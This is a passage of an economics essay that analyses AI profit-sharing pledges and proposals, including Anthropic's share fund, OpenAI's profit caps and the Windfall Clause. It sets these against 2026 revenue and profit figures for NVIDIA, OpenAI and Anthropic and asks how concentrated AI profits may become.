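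The third source of money is employees, whose donations will probably be the first to reach charities in large amounts. About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones. TechCrunch valued the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's matching shares at $53 billion, at $95 a share. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and a donor-advised fund can then hold the money for years, because the law sets no minimum yearly payout.

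The cash commitments are much smaller. Those Canelakes lists include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. Together these equal less than 1% of the value of the fund's shares.

### Funds for citizens

OpenAI published a policy paper in April 2026 that, according to EconoTimes, calls for a Public Wealth Fund holding diversified long-term assets, including AI companies and businesses that use AI. The fund could pay its returns to citizens, so that people who own no shares would also gain. The paper leaves open where the money to buy the assets would come from.

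That is a large omission, but the diversification is a good idea, because a fund that owns a little of everything doesn't have to guess which firms will profit from AI. OpenAI's other proposal, that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity, does say where the assets would come from, but the government would own shares only in companies classified as AI companies.

With OpenAI valued at $852 billion and Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, a 5% stake in both would be worth about $118 billion. A fund of that size that paid out 4% a year would distribute $4.7 billion, or about $14 for each American. To pay each American $1,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need $8.5 trillion. The stake would therefore matter to household incomes only if the companies became many times more valuable, so the proposal is another bet on very large returns, even though it has no formal threshold.

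Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amodei has suggested paying for a universal basic income with a tax on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. A capital gains tax would apply to some people who profit from AI without working at an AI company, and to founders who revoked their pledges.

The Windfall Trust, the permanent fund that grew out of the Windfall Clause, is meant to serve people everywhere. It doesn't strictly need a windfall, since it can invest whatever donors give it, but it can't make anyone contribute. If Anthropic gave it the Public Benefit Fund's entire first stake, a 4% payout would be $2.8 billion a year, or $2.80 for each of the poorest billion people.

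| Commitment or proposal | Trigger | Rate | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | None | 80% of their shares | Causes the founders choose | Announced, revocable |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | None for the first 5%; a higher company value for more | 5%, plus 2% per step | Undecided | Shares contributed, no payment schedule |
| Anthropic employee match | An employee's pledge | One or three shares for each pledged | Charities | Operating, but most shares still locked up |
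| OpenAI's equity proposal | None | 5% of equity | US government | Proposal |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | None | Not set | Citizens | Proposal |
| Windfall Trust | None needed | Whatever donors give | All of humanity, poorest first | In development |

### A flat 20% and the windfall function

Anthropic says its fund, the founders' pledges and the employee program together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Suppose a firm instead promised a flat 20% of its profit every year. The table compares that promise with the 2020 windfall function, under which a firm owes nothing on profit below 0.1% of GWP and the 20% rate starts only at 1%. The table again assumes a GWP of $120 trillion.

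| Firm's yearly profit | Share of GWP | Flat 20% | Windfall function |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 0.05% | $12 billion | nothing |
| $600 billion | 0.5% | $120 billion | $4.8 billion |
| $6 trillion | 5% | $1.2 trillion | $971 billion |

In the middle row, a company earns $600 billion in a year, more than any company ever has. As a share of world output, that is nearly four times what Saudi Aramco earned in 2018. The windfall function would still take less than 1% of it, while the flat share would take $120 billion.

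Once profit *p* is between 1% and 10% of GWP, the windfall payment, also as a percentage of GWP, is

0.2p − 0.191.

The flat payment is 0.2p, so the windfall function always collects $229 billion less in this range. It collects more than the flat payment only in the 50% bracket, when one firm earns more than about 10.6% of GWP, or $12.8 trillion a year.

Payments at the highest profits are low because of the rates O'Keefe and colleagues chose for their illustration. If the function charged 50% on everything above 1% of GWP, the firm in the bottom row would owe $2.4 trillion, twice the flat amount. Changing the top rate would not change the payments in the upper rows, though. Any pledge that exempts ordinary profits will collect little or nothing from a firm that is merely very successful. If ten firms earned $60 billion each, the flat share would collect $120 billion from them and the windfall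 function nothing.

The best argument for a threshold is that a firm might agree to it. If a firm has a 90% chance of the profit in the top row, a 9% chance of the middle one and a 1% chance of the bottom one, a flat 20% pledge would cost it an expected $33.6 billion a year and the windfall function $10.1 billion. Nearly all of the smaller sum comes from the 1% chance of earning $6 trillion, when the firm could best afford to pay. In the meantime it can spend its profits on computing, whereas a firm that gave up a fifth of its profit every year would find it harder to compete with rivals that gave up nothing.

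Paying in shares avoids much of this problem. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count, and the fund's 5% takes nothing from that budget. Existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution, but they keep an unlimited claim on the company's growth, which investors in OpenAI's capped structure did not have. The founders' pledge costs other shareholders nothing.

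Shares can also be valuable before there are any profits to divide. Anthropic had an accounting loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 because it had to revalue some notes as its own value rose. Its cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion. A promise of 20% of reported profit would have paid nothing for those six months, and 20% of the cash flow would have been $780 million. The 5% stake was worth $70 billion that November because investors were paying for profits they expected later.

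When a charity sells shares to help people now, it gives up those shares' claim on AGI's later profits. If it had sold at $83 and the price then rose tenfold, the gain would have gone to the buyers.

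## What each arrangement assumes about the size and concentration of returns

The thresholds in the return cap, the AGI clause, the Foundation's warrant and the Windfall Clause range from less than $20 billion in total to more than $1 trillion a year. A company that earned $1.2 trillion a year, enough to reach the Windfall Clause's 20% rate, would make $100 billion a month, the same amount as in the 2023 definition of AGI.

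The table compares each trigger with annual gross world product of $120 trillion. V is the value AI adds in a year, c is the share of V that AI developers and their suppliers keep as profit, and s is the leading firm's share of that profit.

| Trigger | What it measures | Size | Compared with a year's GWP | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, 2019 contract | Ability | No sum | – | Large V, any c and s |
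| First-round caps, 2019 | Cumulative payouts | $17.6 billion | 0.015% | Modest V, one successful company |
| AGI, 2023 contract | Cumulative profits | About $100 billion | 0.08% | Modest V, ordinary c and s |
| All caps, 2023 | Cumulative payouts | $275 billion before yearly increases | 0.23% | Larger V, OpenAI among several leaders |
| Foundation's warrant | Company value in October 2040 | Nearly $6 trillion | 5% | Large V, OpenAI well ahead of most rivals |
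| Windfall Clause, 20% rate | Profit in one year | $1.2 trillion | 1% | Very large V, c × s above 1% |

The warrant depends on OpenAI's share price, so the company value it requires rises whenever OpenAI sells new shares. That value was $5 trillion at the recapitalization. OpenAI has since raised more than $130 billion, most recently at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). By a rough calculation, the share price has slightly more than doubled, and ten times the original price would now value the company at nearly $6 trillion. The share price would have to grow by about 12% a year from now to reach that level by October 2040.

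### How much value AI would have to create

Totals, yearly profits and company values are hard to compare directly, so the next table converts them all to yearly profit by spreading the totals over ten years and assuming that investors value a company at 25 times its profit. It then shows how large V would have to be for the leading firm to earn that profit. Both columns assume that the leading firm earns half of the industry's profit. One uses a capture share of 10%, so the firm keeps 5% of V, and the other uses Nordhaus's historical capture share of 2.2%, so it keeps 1.1%.

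| Trigger | Yearly profit | V needed if the firm keeps 5% | V needed if it keeps 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, 2023 contract | $10 billion | $0.2 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| All caps, 2023 | $27.5 billion | $0.55 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| Foundation's warrant | $240 billion | $4.8 trillion | $22 trillion |
| Windfall Clause, 20% rate | 1% of GWP | $30 trillion | $1,200 trillion |

The last figure is so large because AI's own contribution raises GWP, and the windfall threshold rises with it. A firm's profit as a share of the enlarged economy is

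c × s × V / (120 + V), with V in trillions of dollars,

which is always less than c × s. A firm that keeps less than 1% of the value AI creates can therefore never reach the 20% bracket, however rich AI makes the world. Extreme growth alone won't trigger the Windfall Clause. It also takes a firm that can hold on to a good part of the gains.

By contrast, growth and inflation make the dollar thresholds easier to pass. If GWP grows by 5% a year in dollars, a profit of $240 billion in 2040 will be only about 0.1% of GWP. The warrant would then start to pay at roughly the level where the Windfall Clause's 1% obligation begins.

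The 2023 definition of AGI looks odd on this scale. By The Decoder's account, it kept the condition that AI outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and added a $100 billion profit condition. People earn very roughly half of GWP by working, so most of that work is worth over $30 trillion a year. A company whose AI did that much work could make $10 billion a year by keeping 0.03% of the work's value. A system that really met the first condition would therefore almost automatically have met the profit condition, unless competition had driven prices down nearly to cost.

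Unlike the other arrangements, the AGI clause also needed a moment that people could recognize. A company that passes the Windfall Clause's 1% threshold by a dollar owes another 20 cents, and an investor who reaches her cap gives up only the returns above it. Even the warrant pays more the further the share price is above its threshold. Misjudging when these thresholds are crossed costs little, whereas a declaration of AGI could have ended payments worth a fifth of OpenAI's revenue.

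### One winner, several, or one per industry

OpenAI's cap assumed that a single company could earn enormous sums, but it did not require a monopoly. If the AI industry made $1.2 trillion a year, OpenAI would need 2.3% of that to pay off the 2023 caps in ten years, ignoring the yearly increases, so forty companies with equal shares could each do the same. OpenAI's 2019 offer to merge with another organization to avoid a race also makes sense only if there are serious rivals.

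Altman nevertheless wrote in a 2025 letter that the cap had suited a world with "one dominant AGI effort". He recalled that in OpenAI's early days, many people imagined AGI as an oracle that would advise scientists and presidents, and thought a few trusted people should control it. The sole owner of such an oracle might earn so much that the exact level of the cap hardly mattered. By 2025 he was describing a widely used tool that needed hundreds of billions of dollars of computing. With several sellers and costs that high, payouts could easily end up near the caps, so both investors and the nonprofit would care a great deal about the exact level. Altman didn't put it this way, but this is a more sensible reading of his letter than the claim that competition makes a cap pointless.

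The Windfall Clause depends much more on concentration. O'Keefe and colleagues expected AI to favor large firms because serving one more customer costs little, and because a general system can apply what it learns in one field to another. A firm with data from medicine, law and finance might then outcompete three firms that each specialize in one. They also noted that if skills don't transfer well between fields, AI could instead produce a separate monopoly in each industry.

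Suppose AI companies together earn $6 trillion a year. If one firm earned all of it, that firm would owe $971 billion under the Oxford schedule. If ten firms each monopolized a different industry and earned $600 billion, they would owe $48 billion in total. The public would receive about a twentieth as much from the ten firms, even though customers in each industry would still face a monopolist.

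Antitrust law would not necessarily prevent either outcome. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American law punishes anticompetitive conduct but allows a firm to hold a monopoly and charge monopoly prices if it has done nothing else wrong. They find it hard to imagine a firm reaching the 50% bracket, because at a profit margin of 20% its sales would have to equal half of GWP. But software that replaces paid workers could have a much higher margin, and at a 50% margin, sales of a fifth of GWP would be enough.

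### How much of the value lies above a cap

An investor who accepts a cap of 100 times her investment gives up any return above that. This could be most of her expected return or almost none of it, depending on how likely extreme outcomes are.

A common way to model start-up returns is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a given multiple falls by the same factor each time the multiple doubles. If an investment succeeds, and success means at least getting the money back, the chance of receiving more than x times the sum invested is

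x^(−α).

The number α (alpha) sets how quickly extreme results become rare. At α = 2, doubling the multiple cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter, and one success in 10,000 returns more than 100 times the investment. At α = 1.1, doubling the multiple cuts the chance to a little under half, and about one success in 160 returns more than 100 times the investment.

The average return is α/(α − 1). The average amount above a cap of k times, counting every outcome below the cap as zero, is k^(1−α)/(α − 1). Dividing this by the average return gives the share of expected value that lies above the cap:

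k^(1−α)/α.

| Cap | α = 1.1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times (Microsoft, 2021 and 2023) | 76% | 27% | 8.3% |
| 20 times (Microsoft, 2019) | 67% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 100 times (first round) | 57% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| 1,540 times (first round by 2040) | 44% | 1.7% | 0.03% |

The chance of total failure doesn't change the share. If nine investments in ten return nothing, the average return and the average excess both fall to a tenth.

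The 100-times cap on first-round investors therefore leaves them 43% of the expected value at α = 1.1 and 99.5% at α = 2, with the rest going to the nonprofit. Musk testified in 2026 that he had no objection to capped investments unless the limits were high enough to allow unlimited returns, The Mendocino Voice reported. The first-round cap easily meets that standard at α = 1.1 but fails it at α = 2.

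The last row of the table uses the multiple that the cap would have reached in 2040 if it rose 20% a year, which a commenter on *Four predictions about OpenAI’s plans to retain nonprofit* calculated. The increases remove about a quarter of the excess claim's value at α = 1.1, three quarters at α = 1.5 and nearly all of it at α = 2. As a share of the investment's whole expected value, though, the loss is largest at α = 1.1, at more than 13%, compared with 5% at α = 1.5 and under half a percent at α = 2. So people who thought extreme returns were relatively likely had the most reason to object to the yearly increases.

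The same commenter notes that Mike Markkula, an early investor in Apple, would have made more than 3 million times his money if he had kept his shares. The chance of a return that large is one in nine trillion at α = 2 and about one in 13 million at α = 1.1. This makes 2 look too high for technology start-ups, although a single famous investment, picked out afterwards, can't establish the value of α.

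The model puts no limit on returns, which is unrealistic because the world economy is finite. If the first round could never receive more than $100 trillion, the share above its cap at α = 1.1 would fall from 57% to 44%. The results also depend on the smallest return that counts as success. If success meant returning at least five times the investment, a cap of 100 would behave like the cap of 20 in the table.

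Beliefs about α mattered less by October 2025, when OpenAI was worth about $500 billion and had already become the kind of success its early investors had bet on. If the caps totaled $275 billion and payouts followed a Pareto distribution with a mean of $500 billion, the excess claim would have been worth 45% of the company at α = 2, 52% at 1.5 and 76% at 1.1. These figures roughly support thezvi's statement that the nonprofit had held the bulk of the profit interests. The true share was lower, because the total caps had risen since 2023 by an amount OpenAI has not published.

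### What a signature reveals

A promise that binds only in unlikely circumstances is easy to make, so signing it is weak evidence of generosity, though it may be better evidence of what the signatory expects.

O'Keefe and colleagues worried that the public might take a firm's signing of the Windfall Clause as a boast that it will soon be colossal. They reply that the opposite inference is sounder. The likelier a windfall is, the more the pledge can be expected to cost shareholders, so a firm that expects one should be less willing to sign.

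For example, suppose half of all firms have a 10% chance of a windfall and the other half have a 0.1% chance. If a fifth of the first group and three fifths of the second sign, the average chance is about 5% across all firms but only 2.6% among signatories.

This seems right for firms that everyone already takes seriously, but probably not for firms with almost no chance of a windfall. A bakery could sign at no cost, but it wouldn't bother because it would get no credit for signing. The firms most likely to sign are those whose chance of a windfall is large enough to earn them goodwill but too small to make the promise expensive.

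OpenAI introduced the cap in 2019 while predicting that it would create far more value than it owed investors. This is consistent with the reasoning above, because the investors gave up the returns above the cap and OpenAI's nonprofit received them. To make up for the 100-times cap, an investor who believed in α = 2 would have wanted a stake only 0.5% larger, while one who believed in α = 1.1 would have wanted a stake 2.3 times as large. If the nonprofit expected extreme returns and its investors mostly didn't, the cap was a good trade for both, because each side gave up something it thought was worth little.

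The identity of the investors weakens this inference, however. OpenAI named Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation among them, and a charity might be happy for its excess returns to go to another charity. Microsoft is a better test, because the $92 billion that its caps allowed was also the return it targeted in early 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If Microsoft planned to earn exactly the maximum, it didn't expect the caps to cost it much. But the "target" may just have been the cap itself, which the contract called the "target redemption amount", as Luciano-Adams reports.

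By 2025 the nonprofit was willing to exchange its claim on extreme returns for ordinary shares and a warrant. That could mean it no longer expected such returns. But the reason Taylor gave was that it wanted money before AGI arrived, and a charity might for that reason sell a claim that pays only after AGI, even if it thinks the claim is valuable.

The Pareto calculation also shows that profits can be very unlikely and still be the main reason to invest. At α = 1.1, fewer than 1% of successes return more than 100 times the investment, yet the returns above that level supply 57% of the expected value. In the Oxford argument, O'Keefe and colleagues say the Windfall Clause would barely weaken the incentive to innovate, because it applies to profits so unlikely that they make up very little of a firm's present value. That follows only if extreme profits are rare enough, or far enough away, to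 outweigh their size.

O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons why a pledge could cost firms almost nothing and still be worth much to the public. The first is that it could calm fears about AI even if no firm ever paid, which is possible but hard to measure. The second, which is stronger, is that shareholders should discount a distant cost heavily, while the public should not discount harms such as a lasting concentration of power at the same rate. Something worth $1 in 2060 was worth 2 cents in 2019 at a shareholder's rate of 10% a year, but 44 cents at a rate of 2%.

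### Effects on racing

If the first laboratory to build AGI earns $6 trillion in its first year and the runner-up earns $600 billion, the $5.4 trillion gap is a reason to hurry. Each arrangement changes that gap differently.

A cap removes investors' financial gap between winning and coming second. If OpenAI's investors had $275 billion left to collect, they would collect all of it either way, so they would have no financial reason to press for speed over safety. But the nonprofit would receive $5.725 trillion if OpenAI won and $325 billion if it came second, which is again a gap of $5.4 trillion. The cap moved the whole incentive from the investors to the nonprofit, with its mission as the only restraint.

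The AGI clause gave OpenAI another reason to hurry. With revenue of $50 billion a year, OpenAI would have kept an extra $20 billion by reaching AGI two years sooner, because its payments to Microsoft would have stopped. No reported term required OpenAI to reach AGI before its rivals, so the clause rewarded speed even if OpenAI was behind them. Microsoft had the opposite incentive, which was awkward because it supplied most of the computing. These sums are small compared with $5.4 trillion, but they were much more certain.

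A windfall pledge narrows the gap between winner and loser. Under the Oxford schedule, the winner would keep about $5.03 trillion and the runner-up $595 billion, shrinking the gap by 18%. In the race model of Bova and colleagues, a flat-rate pledge doesn't slow firms that care only about their own money, but the Oxford schedule would slow even these firms somewhat because it takes a larger share of the winner's profit. The runner-up would keep 11.8% as much as the winner, up from 10% without the pledge, which in that model lets the leader be about 2% safer.

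The warrant affects the race less than any of these do, because it depends on the share price in 2040 and not on who builds AGI first. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could still bias the Foundation's safety committee.

OpenAI no longer has a cap, and its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on AGI. The Foundation holds about 22% of the shares. If OpenAI paid out all its profit in the same example, the Foundation would gain roughly $1.2 trillion from OpenAI finishing first instead of second. The other shareholders would gain about $4.2 trillion, whereas a cap would have left them indifferent between the two outcomes.

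## How much of AI's value its developers were capturing by 2026

Nordhaus estimated that innovators in US business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the gains from innovation from 1948 to 2001. He used productivity growth to measure the total gains because he had no list of inventions and their values. A firm that learns to produce more cheaply can cut its prices or keep the savings as extra profit. Nordhaus estimated how much of the savings became profit above the normal return on capital, and how quickly competitors eroded it. Innovators kept about 7% of the gains at first, and that share shrank by about a fifth each year.

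These two numbers give the share of an innovation's total value that its maker keeps. If the innovation is worth the same amount every year forever, the share is

k × d / (d + f),

where k is the share kept in the first year, f is the fraction of that share lost each year, and d is the discount rate. A discount rate of 9% reproduces Nordhaus's 2.2%. The table uses the same rate for three invented AI cases and applies each result to $12 trillion of added yearly output, or about 10% of GWP.

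| Case | Kept in first year | Lost each year | Kept overall | Industry's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's estimate | 7% | 20% | 2.2% | $264 billion |
| High prices, rivals copy quickly | 30% | 75% | 3.2% | $386 billion |
| High prices, usual copying | 30% | 20% | 9.3% | $1.1 trillion |
| High prices, a lasting lead | 30% | 5% | 19% | $2.3 trillion |

At Nordhaus's rate, the whole AI industry would make about $260 billion a year. Even if one company earned all of it, its earnings would equal only 0.2% of the enlarged world economy. The second case gives a similar result to the first, even though the developers keep four times as much at the start, because they can charge the high price for only a few months.

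Nordhaus's figure leaves out the normal return on capital, while the Windfall Clause counts all profit. AI companies use so much capital that their reported profits could be well above $260 billion even if his estimate were exactly right.

AI could also differ from the average innovation because it can replace workers directly, so its seller might be able to charge nearly as much as the workers cost. Suppose an employee costs $60,000 a year and an AI that does the same job costs $10,000 to run, a gain of $50,000. A company with the only such AI could charge almost $60,000 and keep nearly all of the gain. If it had a rival, its profit would depend on how much better its AI was than the rival's, however much cheaper both were than people. If the rival's AI cost $15,000 to run, the company would have to charge less than that and could keep at most $5,000, or 10% of the gain. If the rival's AI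 were equally good, the price would fall toward $10,000 and customers would keep almost all of the gain.

### Most of the profit is in chips

NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used for AI, reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026. Its operating profit, which leaves out tax and investment gains, was $77.5 billion. The quarters shown for the other companies in the table ended in September.

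| Business | Layer | Revenue | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Chips | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| Google Cloud | Cloud | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic | Models | $17.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | –3% |
| OpenAI | Models | $10.0 billion | –$13.5 billion | –135% |

The Google Cloud figures come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google also develops its own models and chips, so its cloud profit comes from more than one layer. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives both model developers' revenue and Anthropic's loss. OpenAI's own adjusted loss of $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The table includes that pay. Anthropic's adjusted margin, which excludes similar costs,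 was a positive 15%.

Much of the model developers' revenue goes to the companies that supply their computing and chips. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost. NVIDIA's gross margin is about 75%, so if it supplied all the equipment, about 60 cents of each dollar spent on a data center would become its gross profit.

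Anthropic, though, went from earning 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025 to earning $2.08 two quarters later. A developer's share of the profit could therefore change a lot within a year. Anthropic has also signed contracts for $630 billion of computing and equipment, by Tully's count. It cannot cancel about 70% of that, so it will owe suppliers that money even if sales disappoint.

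At the pace of these quarters, the four businesses in the table together make nearly $300 billion a year. To earn that much while keeping 2.2% of the value they created, innovators would have to add about $13.5 trillion a year. Growth rates in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) imply that the world economy grew by about $13 trillion, in 2026 prices, in the four years after 2022. At a 2.2% share, AI would have to account for all of that growth. If AI accounted for a tenth of it, these four businesses are earning the equivalent of about 23% of the value AI adds.

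Nordhaus's rate could still be right for AI. World output excludes some of AI's value, such as what people get from free chatbots. More importantly, NVIDIA's customers are paying for what they expect AI to earn later. OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in, so some of NVIDIA's profit is money that OpenAI's investors put up. NVIDIA also invests in AI companies, and it spent $42.4 billion on other companies' shares in the six months to July 2026.

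Accounting rules add to the effect. If a cloud company buys $6 billion of chips that last six years, NVIDIA records about $4 billion of operating profit right away, while the buyer records a cost of $1 billion in each of the six years. In the first year, the two companies together appear to have made $3 billion before the chips have earned anything. The amounts involved are large. Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026), a Japanese investor's summary of Alphabet's filing, gives the company's capital spending for the third quarter of 2026 as $51.4 billion, more than its $42.3 billion of cash from operations.

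Profits in 2026 are weak evidence of what share of AI's value its developers will capture in the long run. If AI turns out to be worth less than chip buyers expect, NVIDIA will already have been paid for value that AI never produced.

### What the Windfall Clause would collect

Under the Windfall Clause, a signatory would pay 1% of the part of its pre-tax profit that falls between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product. The IMF's April projection puts gross world product at $126.3 trillion for 2026, so payments would start at a profit of $126.3 billion.

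| Company | Profit | Share of GWP | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, four quarters to October 2026 | about $270 billion | 0.21% | about $1.4 billion |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 times four | $162 billion (operating) | 0.13% | $360 million |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $124 billion | 0.10% | $54 million |
| OpenAI | loss | – | nothing |
| Anthropic | loss | – | nothing |

NVIDIA's total assumes a tax rate of about 17% in the latest quarter. Microsoft's profit is compared with gross world product for 2025 ($118.2 trillion). Its payment would probably be higher if based on more recent profits.

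NVIDIA had already crossed the threshold in its previous financial year, the year to January 2026, when it made $141.5 billion before tax, or 0.12% of GWP for 2025. It would have owed $233 million. Its profit then nearly doubled in nine months, but its payment would have risen about sixfold, because most of the earlier profit fell below the threshold.

A payment of $1.4 billion would be easy for NVIDIA to afford. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter alone.

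A chip supplier has thus reached the first paying bracket before any company founded to build AGI. A Windfall Clause signed only by OpenAI and Anthropic would have collected nothing in 2026, even though spending on AI had made their supplier extraordinarily profitable. Alphabet is a partial exception because it owns DeepMind, whose founders set out to build AGI. But Google Cloud earned only about a quarter of Alphabet's third-quarter operating profit. Alphabet's other businesses, mainly search advertising, earned about $118 billion a year at that quarter's pace, just short of the threshold.

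At this level of profit, the payment also depends heavily on how profit is defined. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion in the quarter on shares it owns. Subtracting that loss lowers its yearly profit pace to about $128 billion and its payment to $14 million. NVIDIA (2026), by contrast, counted $23.7 billion of gains on shares in its pre-tax profit for the six months to July. A signatory could therefore owe more because the stock market rose, without any increase in its sales.

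If the contract adjusted GWP for lower prices in poorer countries, the threshold for 2026 would be $222.8 billion. NVIDIA would still pass it but owe only about $470 million, and Alphabet and Microsoft would owe nothing.

To reach the 20% rate, at 1% of GWP, NVIDIA would need a yearly profit of $1.26 trillion. That is 4.7 times its profit in the four quarters to October. Its quarterly operating profit rose by 115% in a year, and two more years of such growth would probably be enough. But if revenue also kept growing as it has, customers would then be spending about $1.9 trillion a year on NVIDIA's products, and they could hardly do that for long unless they were earning a similar amount from AI.

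The model developers are much further from even the first threshold. At a pre-tax margin of 30%, a company would need about $420 billion in annual sales to reach it, which is about ten times OpenAI's annualized sales in the third quarter and six times Anthropic's.

### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI and Anthropic have no combined operating profit to divide, so the best available evidence on concentration between them is their revenue.

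OpenAI had far more revenue than Anthropic in 2025, with $13.1 billion for the full year, while Anthropic had $1.16 billion in the first half. By the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic had passed OpenAI, with $11.6 billion against $6.7 billion. In the third quarter Anthropic had about 63% of the two companies' combined revenue. That figure somewhat overstates its lead, because Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

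ChatGPT's early popularity gave OpenAI one of the strongest starting positions in the history of software, but its lead in revenue disappeared within about a year. Anthropic's lead may not be any safer. Its revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%.

Technical leads have been short as well. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and stayed ahead for about a year. In September 2024 it previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well. R1 was also an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download and run it. Any cloud company can offer such a model, so the price of that level of ability falls toward the cost of the computing.

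These episodes are from before 2026 and are too few to establish a typical lag. But if a capability goes from exclusive to freely available in less than a year, its developer is in the second case of the first table, where high early prices add little to profit over time.

The number of serious competitors seems to be growing. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in August 2026 that a single lab had been driving the construction boom a year earlier, and that there were now "multiple frontier labs scaling in parallel". Huang has an interest in saying so, because investors worry about suppliers that depend on one customer. But the revenue figures support his description, and Google, whose Gemini app has a billion users, is a third large developer.

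The companies are also moving into one another's markets. O'Keefe and colleagues had considered that each industry might have its own AI monopoly. For a while, the market seemed to be dividing, with Anthropic selling coding tools to businesses and OpenAI selling mostly to consumers. But OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from businesses, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). 金融界 reports that OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter and that the company cut the price of its latest models to win more business customers.

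Price cuts normally reduce the share of value that sellers keep, but they can make a market bigger. OpenAI charged less in the quarter, yet its adjusted loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue because sales grew faster than costs, although its total loss still grew. At least for now, AI developers' business is becoming much larger and less concentrated.

Chips are different, since NVIDIA alone earned 87% of the combined operating profit of the two profitable businesses in the earlier table. Adding Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses and the companies that manufacture chips would lower this share considerably, but it would still be far larger than any model developer's. NVIDIA's gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026, so Google's and Amazon's own chips have not yet forced it to cut prices much. If extreme and concentrated profits require a company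 that rivals can't quickly match, NVIDIA is closer to being one than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Whether AGI would change this

People who expect AGI to produce a single winner can reasonably answer that we can't learn much from any of this. Today, human researchers at several companies improve AI at roughly similar speeds. But an AI that did the research itself could speed up progress at the first company to have it, and a short lead might become permanent.

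If a leader is six months ahead when its AI makes research ten times faster, it will make five years of progress at the old pace before its rival reaches the same point. Its AI might then be able to do whole categories of work that the rival's cannot. In the earlier example, the leader would be competing only with the $60,000 employee and could keep nearly all of the $50,000 gain.

Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic's core business plan is self-improving AI, and the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The filing is not neutral evidence, because a company preparing to sell shares has reasons both to promise something enormous and to warn about every risk. Mowshowitz's reading also suggests that Anthropic expects its rivals to achieve self-improving AI, in which case no company would be the only one to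 have it for long.

A leader's advantage in ability can grow without its lead in time getting longer. If a rival follows the same path six months behind, in six months it will be able to do everything the leader can do now. The leader would earn very high profits on its newest abilities and ordinary profits on the rest. Because progress would be so fast, those newest abilities might be worth a great deal, but the leader would have to keep replacing them.

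The lead can become permanent only if something stops the rival from catching up. The leader could keep its best models for internal use, so that competitors couldn't learn from their answers. It could use its early profits to buy up scarce chips, or use its AI to take over other industries before anyone could respond. These all seem possible, and the 2026 revenue figures provide almost no evidence for or against them.

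Computing power may also limit how much research speeds up. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, an AI that did the other half instantly would only double the pace, so in six months the leader would make one year of progress instead of five. One of the main uncertainties is therefore the extent to which better research ideas can replace experiments.

These arguments concern how concentrated the profits would be and how much of AI's value developers could keep, but they do not settle how much value there would be. If AI turned out to be only moderately useful, a company with a lasting lead could become very rich without its profits coming near 1% of GWP.

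Even a lab with a permanent lead would have to buy computing power. NVIDIA keeps two thirds of its revenue as operating profit while selling to several labs, and it would have a strong reason to charge more to a customer with trillions to spend. The lab would need its own chips or another strong supplier to avoid sharing much of its profit with NVIDIA.
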